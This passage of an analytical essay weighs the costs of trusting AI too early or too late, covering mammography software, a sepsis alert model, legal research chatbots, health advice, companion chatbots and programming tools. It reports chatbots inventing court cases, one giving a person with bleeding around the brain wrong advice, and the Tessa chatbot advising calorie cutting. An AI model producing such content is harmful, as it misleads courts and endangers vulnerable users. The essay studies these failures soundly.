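If the main reason for delay is to protect jobs, the delay estimate shows voters roughly how many injury crashes that would involve. Suppose each full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year. A service that drives 50 million miles a year would then replace about 1,250 drivers and avoid 60 to 155 injury crashes a year. Keeping it out would mean one extra injury crash a year for every 8 to 20 jobs protected, or for somewhat more jobs if those drivers are safer than average. Some voters might accept that,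 while others might prefer to allow the cars and compensate the drivers.

A ban meant to protect jobs also has no natural end, because the cars threaten more jobs as they improve. California's freeway ban is different because Waymo can get it lifted by showing that its cars can handle the conditions in which they failed.

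## Medical AI: adopted before it worked, ignored when it did

Health systems may have trusted AI both too early and too late in breast cancer screening. US clinics widely adopted early software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast), although it didn't help radiologists find more cancer. Newer AI does help them find more, but in late 2026 some countries were still testing or considering it.

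A radiologist reading a mammogram can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. After an alarm, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, sometimes including a biopsy, where a doctor removes tissue to check for cancer. Few of the women screened have cancer, so most recalls are false alarms.

### Software that spread before it worked

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising results on sets of mammograms chosen for testing. In 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

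Researchers followed 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002 to find out how the software worked in practice. They had records of 429,345 mammograms and knew which women received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year.

Seven of the clinics started using the software during the study. Their radiologists then recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. They found hardly any more cancers, 4.20 per 1,000 compared with 4.15 before. For every 100,000 mammograms, that means about 3,100 more recalls, 290 more biopsies and 5 more cancers found, and the increase in cancers found could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that using the software nationwide would add about $550 million a year to the cost of screening.

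The software showed radiologists nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that pointed to a cancer, which is the problem with rare dangers that Parasuraman and Riley described. Even a radiologist who dismissed 99% of the false marks would recall about 20 healthy women for each cancer the software marked.

The share of cancers that radiologists caught at the seven clinics rose from 80.4% to 84.0% after the software arrived, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms there in that period, too few to tell whether the gain was real or due to chance. The increase in false alarms may also have been unusually large at these clinics. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, centres that adopted the software went from recalling 8.4% of women to 8.9%, and the share of cancers they caught didn't change.

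Researchers later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. With or without it, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and raised false alarms at about the same rate. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

The software may even have made some radiologists worse at finding cancer. The study's 107 radiologists who used it for only some mammograms caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. If the software caused the whole gap, they would miss about 30 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms when using it. But they may have used it on harder scans, and the researchers urged caution about this result. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, because in an earlier experiment radiologists were more likely to overlook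 some kinds of visible tumour if the software hadn't marked them.

By 2015 the US was spending more than $400 million a year on the software. This trust was premature, but individual radiologists were hardly to blame. The early tests measured whether the software could mark cancers, when they should have measured whether radiologists did better with it. Insurers then paid clinics for using it whether or not it helped.

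A large trial would have been cheap by comparison. England is spending £10 million on a three-year trial of newer AI involving nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If Medicare had waited for a similar trial before raising its payments, the US could have avoided years of spending on software that didn't work.

### AI that finds more cancers

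Newer systems learn what cancer looks like from large numbers of past mammograms. The best evidence about them comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

The trial's AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, about nine in ten of them, and two radiologists read the rest. The AI also highlighted suspicious spots on the riskier scans, but the researchers told radiologists to examine each scan before turning the highlights on. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both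 groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

The researchers then followed both groups for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found that screening had caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial achieved its main aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

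The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the other group, but Gommers and colleagues present those numbers only descriptively.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't measure the benefit to patients either. The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers found at screening or in the next two years. Every extra cancer AI finds raises the percentage, even if it would never have harmed anyone. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, the figure would still have risen to about 78%.

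The German PRAIM study tested another system, made by Vara, on a larger scale but without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists, who chose for each scan whether to use the AI. After a statistical correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

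The correction was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal. They read the more suspicious ones in their old software, which had a better zoom. The AI group therefore had easier scans and fewer cancers to find. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so about half of the estimated gain depends on the correction. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

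More direct evidence supports the German result. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed a warning. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but a gain of up to 1 per 1,000 is believable.

The table compares the effects of the older software and the newer AI. An invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding breast tissue, while an in situ cancer is still confined to where it began and may never become dangerous.

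| Change per 100,000 screenings | Older software, seven US clinics | Newer AI, Swedish trial | Newer AI, German study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 3,100 more | 150 more | 100 fewer |
| Cancers found | 5 more | 142 more | 100 more |
| Invasive cancers found | 35 fewer | 99 more | 40 more |
| In situ cancers found | 40 more | 43 more | 60 more |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, including all the changes in cancers found at the US clinics, both European changes in recalls, and the German rise in invasive cancers. But the Swedish trial had about one extra recall for each extra cancer found, while the US researchers estimated 157 for the older software. The newer AI also had a tougher baseline, because it was compared with two radiologists per scan, and US clinics usually have one.

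### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a screening programme reads mammograms from 100,000 women a year and waits a year before adopting AI. According to the Swedish figures, it will find 142 fewer cancers that year than it would have with AI, although the true number could be from about 45 to 250. According to the German figures, it will find about 100 fewer.

Most of the women with these cancers will still be diagnosed, at their next screening or when they notice a symptom. The harm from the delay depends on how much the cancer worsens in the meantime. In the Swedish trial, AI found 142 more cancers per 100,000 women at screening, but there were only 21 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an uncertainty range for that second figure equivalent to 70 fewer to 28 more. The other 120 or so cancers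 would have been found even later or not at all, unless the AI group happened to have more cancer.

Some of the extra cancers are probably overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman but led to unnecessary surgery or other treatment. The risk is greatest with in situ cancers, which made up 60% of the extra cancers in Germany but 30% in Sweden. The Swedish trial also found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to become dangerous.

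Neither study measured deaths, so an estimate of lives lost needs assumptions. Suppose that half of the extra in situ cancers and a tenth of the extra invasive ones are harmless, and that finding the remaining invasive cancers earlier saves 1 woman in 20. A year's delay would then lead to about 4 extra deaths per 100,000 women screened on the Swedish figures and 2 on the German ones. It would also spare just over 30 women unnecessary treatment. If earlier detection saved 1 in 10 instead, the number of extra deaths would be 4 to 9.

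These shares are guesses, and better estimates would need longer follow-up. If AI is mostly finding dangerous cancers early, women screened with it should have fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, at their next screenings than women screened without it. If it is mostly finding harmless cancers, later screening results will be much the same in both groups.

Computer models can only partly fill the gap. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* simulates US women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. It estimates that adding AI would mean 2.1 fewer missed cancers and 49 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. But the model's figures for the AI's accuracy come from published data on such systems, so it can't show whether a clinic would achieve that accuracy.

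The delay also uses up radiologists' time. In the Swedish trial, AI saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. Most of the trial's radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. At 5,000 each, 92,000 readings are a year of screening work for about 18 radiologists. In a country short of radiologists, they could use that time to see women with symptoms sooner, which might save more lives than finding the extra cancers at screening.

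### Whether screening programmes are waiting too long

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. England began its trial in November 2026. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times's *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). The service gave a shortage of radiographers as one reason, but AI like Sweden's mostly saves time for radiologists, who read the scans, rather than radiographers, who take them.

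The Swedish results came from one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly very experienced radiologists. A system that works there may need adjusting elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from UK screening services. The AI caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each scan. Both figures are low partly because the study counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for calling a scan suspicious.

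That is a good reason for each programme to run the AI silently for a few months before relying on it, but not to wait for years. The plausible harm in the Swedish trial, at most about 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, is smaller than the plausible benefit, and the saving in radiologists' time is certain. Under the threshold rule, a programme that resembles Sweden's and can't find enough radiologists should probably adopt AI now and monitor it.

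England has a stronger case for a trial, because its programme differs from Sweden's and a trial can bring AI to some women while it collects evidence. Neither England nor Ireland has clearly made the error of premature distrust, since the full Swedish results came out only in January 2026. A programme would make that error if it refused newer AI because computer-aided detection had failed. Clinics were right to reject the older software, but its record is little evidence about a different technology.

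### A sepsis alarm that many hospitals trusted

Epic, which supplies electronic medical records to many US hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save the patient's life. Many hospitals were using the model before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

In a 2021 paper, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, raised alerts for many who didn't, and was much less accurate than Epic had reported. It also identified few of the patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, the ones an alert could help most.

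Wong and colleagues showed that the model predicted sepsis poorly at that hospital, but they did not show that it left patients worse off. The model mostly wasted doctors' time if they ignored its alerts, but it could have delayed treatment if they took the absence of an alert to mean a patient was safe. Measuring the net harm would require comparing similar patients with and without the alerts.

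Later research at Michigan also found that the model was far less accurate when judged only on predictions it made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders appear in the records that the model uses. Some of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from suspicions that doctors already had.

Epic has since released a new version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. That should help with differences between hospitals, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another. Each hospital needs to test its own version, and regulators have to decide how to approve software that keeps changing. A useful test would count only the alerts that came before doctors suspected sepsis and measure how many of those patients got treatment sooner.

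### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

Doctors can use an AI that is more accurate than they are and still not improve. Suppose a doctor catches 85 of 100 cancers and an AI catches 90, including 10 that she misses. If she accepted all of its correct findings and kept her own, they would catch 95 together. If she dismissed half of the 10 findings that were new to her, they would catch 90. If she also became less attentive and missed the 5 cancers that only she would have caught, they would catch 85, the same number she catches alone.

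Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI predictions helped professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make their diagnoses more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is milder than algorithm aversion because they did use them. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image, so they became more confident than they should have been when the two agreed.

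Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work on it together. The German screening study offers some support. Radiologists in the AI group still read the scans the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers, about 95 recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, screening with AI would have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, rather than 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women.

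Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. The 20 women whose cancers the AI had tagged as normal would probably think the recalls worthwhile. A programme could also use the time it saved to read the suspicious scans more carefully.

Radiologists in the German study dismissed about half the warnings they saw (1,156 of 2,233). Nobody yet knows whether they were right. If many of the women whose warnings they dismissed later turn out to have cancer, the radiologists trusted the AI too little, but if few do, they prevented hundreds of unnecessary recalls.

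Doctors in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues also got little from a good system. The researchers asked doctors to diagnose patients from written case descriptions and gave some of them access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The doctors with GPT-4 did hardly better than those who used only their normal reference sources, but GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. This doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors, because someone had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts for the written cases. Current models are much more capable, which could widen the gap between how well AI diagnoses patients and how much it helps doctors do so.

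Nurses followed an AI too readily in another experiment. In their AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers describe asking 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review 10 past intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. For some cases, participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than they were unaided, but when its predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse.

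The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. The nurses couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong and should be ignored. Showing them which vital signs mattered, alongside the prediction, made no significant difference.

These figures imply that if every prediction were as helpful or as misleading as these extremes, the AI would have to be helpful in roughly 59% to 69% of cases before nurses did better with it than without it. A good system should easily exceed that, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the average alone. Missing an emergency usually does more harm than worrying about a stable patient, so the AI would have to be helpful more often if its errors were mostly missed emergencies. The participants were also mostly students, who may defer to an AI more than experienced nurses do, and they were reading records rather than looking after patients.

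The radiologists gave an AI's advice too little weight and the nurses gave it too much, so telling all clinicians to trust AI more, or less, won't solve the problem. Much may depend on when they see the advice. The Swedish and German systems both had radiologists examine a scan before seeing which spots the AI had marked as suspicious, which should make them more likely to keep looking for themselves. A nurse who sees the AI's estimate first has no independent opinion to compare it with. Neither screening study tested this design against an alternative, so we don't know how much it contributed to their success.

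### When doctors lose the skill

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In 2025, researchers studied experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. When these doctors did colonoscopies without the AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the clinics introduced it.

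The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of patients or which of them had a colonoscopy without AI. It also covered only a few months before and after the change. But the explanation is plausible, because a doctor who expects the screen to highlight adenomas has less reason to search for them.

If the effect is real, it changes how we should measure the crossover point. In an invented example, doctors miss 10 of every 100 adenomas before their clinic adopts AI and 12 with it, so the clinic has adopted it too early. After a year, the doctors have lost some skill and would miss 13 without the AI. A manager who now compares colonoscopies with and without it will find that it prevents one miss per 100 adenomas, but patients are still worse off than if the clinic had never adopted it. The AI seems to have passed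 its crossover point only because the doctors have become worse at working without it.

Switching the AI off would raise misses from 12 to 13, and they would stay above 10 until the doctors regained their skill. New doctors who trained with the AI from the start may never have had that skill. Trusting a system too early can therefore do additional harm that continues after people stop using it.

Lost skill matters less if the AI is much better than doctors ever were and is always available. But even in the Swedish trial, software failures kept the AI from analysing the mammograms of 342 women, about 6 in every 1,000 assigned to it. Two radiologists read those scans in the usual way. A hospital whose radiologists could no longer read scans well would need another backup.

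The Swedish trial can't show whether radiologists will lose their skill, because its design kept them in practice. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms with or without AI. Once a programme adopts AI for everyone, radiologists will lose that practice unless the programme schedules some sessions without it. Those sessions would give up part of the benefit, but they would also show whether unaided performance was falling. Hospitals should measure that performance before they introduce AI, because they may be unable to establish a baseline afterwards.

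## Chatbots: false citations, bad advice and forgone help

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for help with almost anything, often with no professional to check the answer. A false answer is usually as fluent and confident as a true one, so it is hard to know how much to trust it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes two participants in an experiment on medical advice who reported nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could have judged from the wording whether the advice was right.

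A chatbot's skill at one task is also weak evidence of its skill at another. A lawyer who can write a good legal argument can almost certainly cite a real case that supports it, but a chatbot may write a good argument and cite a case it invented.

Models also change every few months, and newer versions are sometimes less reliable. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions invented about 25% of their citations, the best version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. A lawyer who judged the default version correctly in August 2024 and kept using ChatGPT without revising that judgment would have trusted it too much by the end of 2025.

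### Invented court cases

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It generated at least six court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz admitted that he had looked for one of them, failed to find it and cited it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the court filing without checking any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz.

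In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the false citations after the airline and the court had questioned them. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, as long as lawyers make sure their filings are accurate.

Even if few citations are false, many documents can contain at least one. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at ChatGPT's best rate, and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster, so the actual share of documents with an invented case would be lower. But a lawyer who has found a few citations correct still has good reason to check the rest.

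Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such filings. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He counted 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

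*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, describes the number of cases as still growing. That is true of the yearly number, since courts issued more of these decisions in 2026 than in all previous years together, but the quarterly number was falling.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some cases reach the database late. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. Later quarterly figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now in it by that date, so roughly 175 were missing. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

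Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues' results don't support a steady improvement, but they only go up to GPT-5.1, so they can't rule out improvement in later models. People may also be checking their citations more often, or making subtler mistakes that courts overlook, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. US federal courts receive about 38,000 civil cases a quarter. The database's 376 cases from the third quarter would equal about 1% of that number even if they had all come from those courts, and they came from many kinds of court in dozens of countries. But the database can't include invented citations that nobody noticed.

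### What false citations cost

Fines are a poor measure of the harm. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports at least $145,000 in US penalties for the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of it from one Oregon case. That is roughly $300 for each case in Charlotin's database that quarter, though the US average may differ because the database also covers other countries.

The Oregon case better shows what a bad filing can cost the other side. A woman sued her brothers for control of the family winery, and her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge made the lawyers pay about $110,000. Most of this was for the defendants' legal fees on that stage of the case, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related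 Sanctions Persist*. The defendants would have owed some of those fees even if every citation had been real.

The woman had sought $12 million, and the judge dismissed her claims for good. He thought she might have used the AI herself. He also called the case "a notorious outlier", so multiplying its cost by 2,334 would greatly overstate the total. Penalties never include some of the harms Castel lists, such as the court's lost time and a client's loss of arguments that real cases would have supported.

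A lawyer can avoid most of this harm by looking up every case the chatbot cites. If the chatbot saves her three hours on a brief and she spends five minutes checking each of 20 citations, she still saves more than an hour. Drafting with careful checks therefore reaches its crossover point much earlier than drafting without them.

Software can help with the checking, but it can't yet do it alone. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system they describe, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors overall but only about half of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false.

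### People without lawyers

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. Their alternative to using a chatbot was different from Schwartz's, since many would otherwise have written their own arguments or never gone to court.

The share of US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards, according to *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which examined about 2.8 million cases. The share had barely changed in the years before the release, and it kept climbing afterwards. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the rise but doesn't prove that they did.

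Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI writing in complaints from two common types of case. Complaints with strong signs cited more law but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others.

We can't tell from these figures whether AI helped or hurt people's cases. Chatbots may have helped people file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped, which would raise the dismissal rate even if AI improved every document. If more people sue and the same share of them win, more people win in total. We would have to weigh those wins against the burden on courts and on people sued without good grounds.

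### Health advice

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as if they had the symptoms at home. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use. Most people in the last group used internet search or their own knowledge.

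When researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were worse than the comparison group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do.

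Information was lost both during the conversations and when people gave their answers. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations. When none did, it was often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's answers, 39% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

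These chatbots had therefore not reached the crossover point for naming a condition. They also made no measurable difference in choosing what to do, which matters more for a patient's safety. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. A patient can also return to a chatbot over several days as symptoms change. But others might do worse, because pain and fear make it harder to follow advice.

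The models in the experiment date from 2024. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers argues that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name those studies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time when the question was written like an exam and 70.1% when it was written the way a patient would ask it. Exam-style questions can therefore make a model look less safe than it is in ordinary use.

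That study had no human users, so it can't show whether people now get better advice. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do. *SymptomAI* (2026) reports a much larger experiment that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five symptom-checking chatbots. The experiment can show which chatbot works best, but because everyone used one, it can't show how people would have done without one.

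Researchers would need to repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models to find out whether health chatbots have passed the crossover point. Better models might ask for missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, which would address both points where information got lost. Until someone tests this, people have better reason to use a chatbot as one source among several than to skip seeing a doctor on its advice.

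### Companionship and crisis support

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, decided to close its telephone helpline and direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Within weeks an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder reported that Tessa had advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and the charity took Tessa down.

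Tessa originally gave only replies that its designers had written in advance, and a randomised trial found that this version reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. The company running it later added generative AI, which could produce new replies, so the trial's sound evidence for the original version hardly applied. The charity added to the risk by withdrawing the helpline, because anyone who got bad advice from Tessa could no longer call someone who might have corrected it.

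Tessa did give the advice, but nobody has measured how much harm it did. Nobody has shown how many people followed it, or compared them with people who called the helpline or found no help.

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots played fictional or famous characters, concern much graver harm. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect children. Other families brought similar claims.

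A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in 2025, without deciding whether her allegations were true. That October, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. In early 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had contributed to the deaths. The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

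Transcripts can show that a chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, which is reason enough to fix it. Estimating net harm is harder. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, and 1 in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. About 100 users would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused or prevented 10 deaths, the change would be hard to detect in the total, and nobody could identify any people it had saved.

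Tests of single replies can't fill this gap. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to one message about a psychiatric emergency. Garcia's allegations were about months of conversation, and a chatbot that responds well to one message might still respond badly later in a long conversation.

### What people lose by refusing chatbots

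Refusing a chatbot can also leave people with worse help, or none. In a trial published in 2025, Dartmouth researchers randomly assigned adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or to join a waiting list. After several weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen further in the Therabot group.

A waiting list is a realistic baseline for people who can't get a therapist, although being on one may discourage them from looking for help elsewhere. Because the trial used that baseline, it can't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist. Therabot's designers trained it on conversations written for therapy, and staff monitored the messages and could step in. These differences make the trial weak evidence about unsupervised companion apps, and the allegations against Character.AI weak evidence about Therabot.

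A ban can keep out useful products as well as harmful ones. Illinois prohibited AI therapy in 2025 but let licensed therapists keep using AI for administrative work. The law may have protected people from untested chatbots. But if a supervised system proves better than waiting months for a therapist, the law will also keep it from people who would benefit.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for some kinds of office work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare staff who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. Staff who had it resolved more problems per hour. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers gained little.

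Staff who followed the suggestions more closely also improved more, though they may have differed in other ways. When the assistant temporarily stopped working, people who had used it still performed better than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study, by contrast, seem to have lost skill. Beginners may learn something from seeing how experts reply that they wouldn't learn from highlights on a screen.

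### Who abstains, and why

Many people who don't use chatbots haven't misjudged them. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about ChatGPT and found that common obstacles to using it included employers' restrictions and a need for training. Women were less likely to use it than men in the same occupation. Telling workers how much time experts thought it could save them barely changed how many used it. Correcting workers' beliefs about a useful tool won't help if their employer forbids it.

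Lawyers have mostly stopped avoiding AI, despite the publicity about invented cases. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students with summer jobs at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some law schools still bar it for most coursework. A school can have good reason to do so even if it thinks the AI is good, because students who never learn to read a case will struggle to notice when a chatbot misdescribes one.

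Other people seem to judge current systems by older ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says specialist legal research tools produce false information 17% to 33% of the time. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) uses the same figures and adds that general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. The 17% to 33% range comes from tests in 2024, and the 58% from models available in 2023.

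Both sources also cite 2026 court cases that suggest the problem persists, so the current rates may still be high. But lawyers can't learn what those rates are from tests that old. If legal researchers have to rely on them, ordinary users are probably even less well informed, since they may remember only that chatbots make things up. There is little direct evidence of how outdated their beliefs are, because few surveys ask people what a current model can do and then compare the answers with tests of that model.

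### A correct verdict that expired

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published a trial of experienced programmers working on software they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took longer on tasks where they could use it, partly because they had to review and correct what the AI wrote. They had expected AI to speed them up, and after finishing the work they still believed that it had.

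This was good evidence of premature trust, at least if the programmers were using AI to save time. It also shows why user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measurement, since people who watch a chatbot write code quickly can easily think they are finishing the work quickly.

METR started a second trial later in 2025, with newer tools. By early 2026, the results suggested that programmers were now faster with AI. The trial probably underestimated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they thought it would help most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more than it had a year before.

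The first result was correct for those programmers and those tools. A manager who used it in mid-2025 to keep AI away from similar work had a good reason, but one still relying on it at the end of 2026 would probably be trusting AI too late. With chatbots, that error takes little effort to avoid. A company can keep a few dozen tasks that an old model failed and retry them whenever a new one comes out, though most of the work will be in checking the answers.

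The second trial also shows that once people won't work without a tool, researchers can no longer compare their work with and without it.

### What an overall estimate would need

To compare the two errors, researchers would need to know how often people use chatbots for each task, what they would otherwise have done, and how large each harm or benefit is. Researchers have some of this information, but not all of it for any single use of chatbots.

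| Use | Number of uses | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Known bad filings, but not all filings written with AI | No direct comparison of errors with and without AI | Fees and fines in some cases |
| Health advice | Surveys of how many people ask | A comparison group, but with acted illness and 2024 models | Standard measures exist, but little data on what happened to patients |
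| Companionship and crises | Mostly known only to companies | A waiting list, for one supervised chatbot | Deaths are countable, but their causes are disputed |
| Office work | Surveys of workers | Trials and staged introductions | Time and money |

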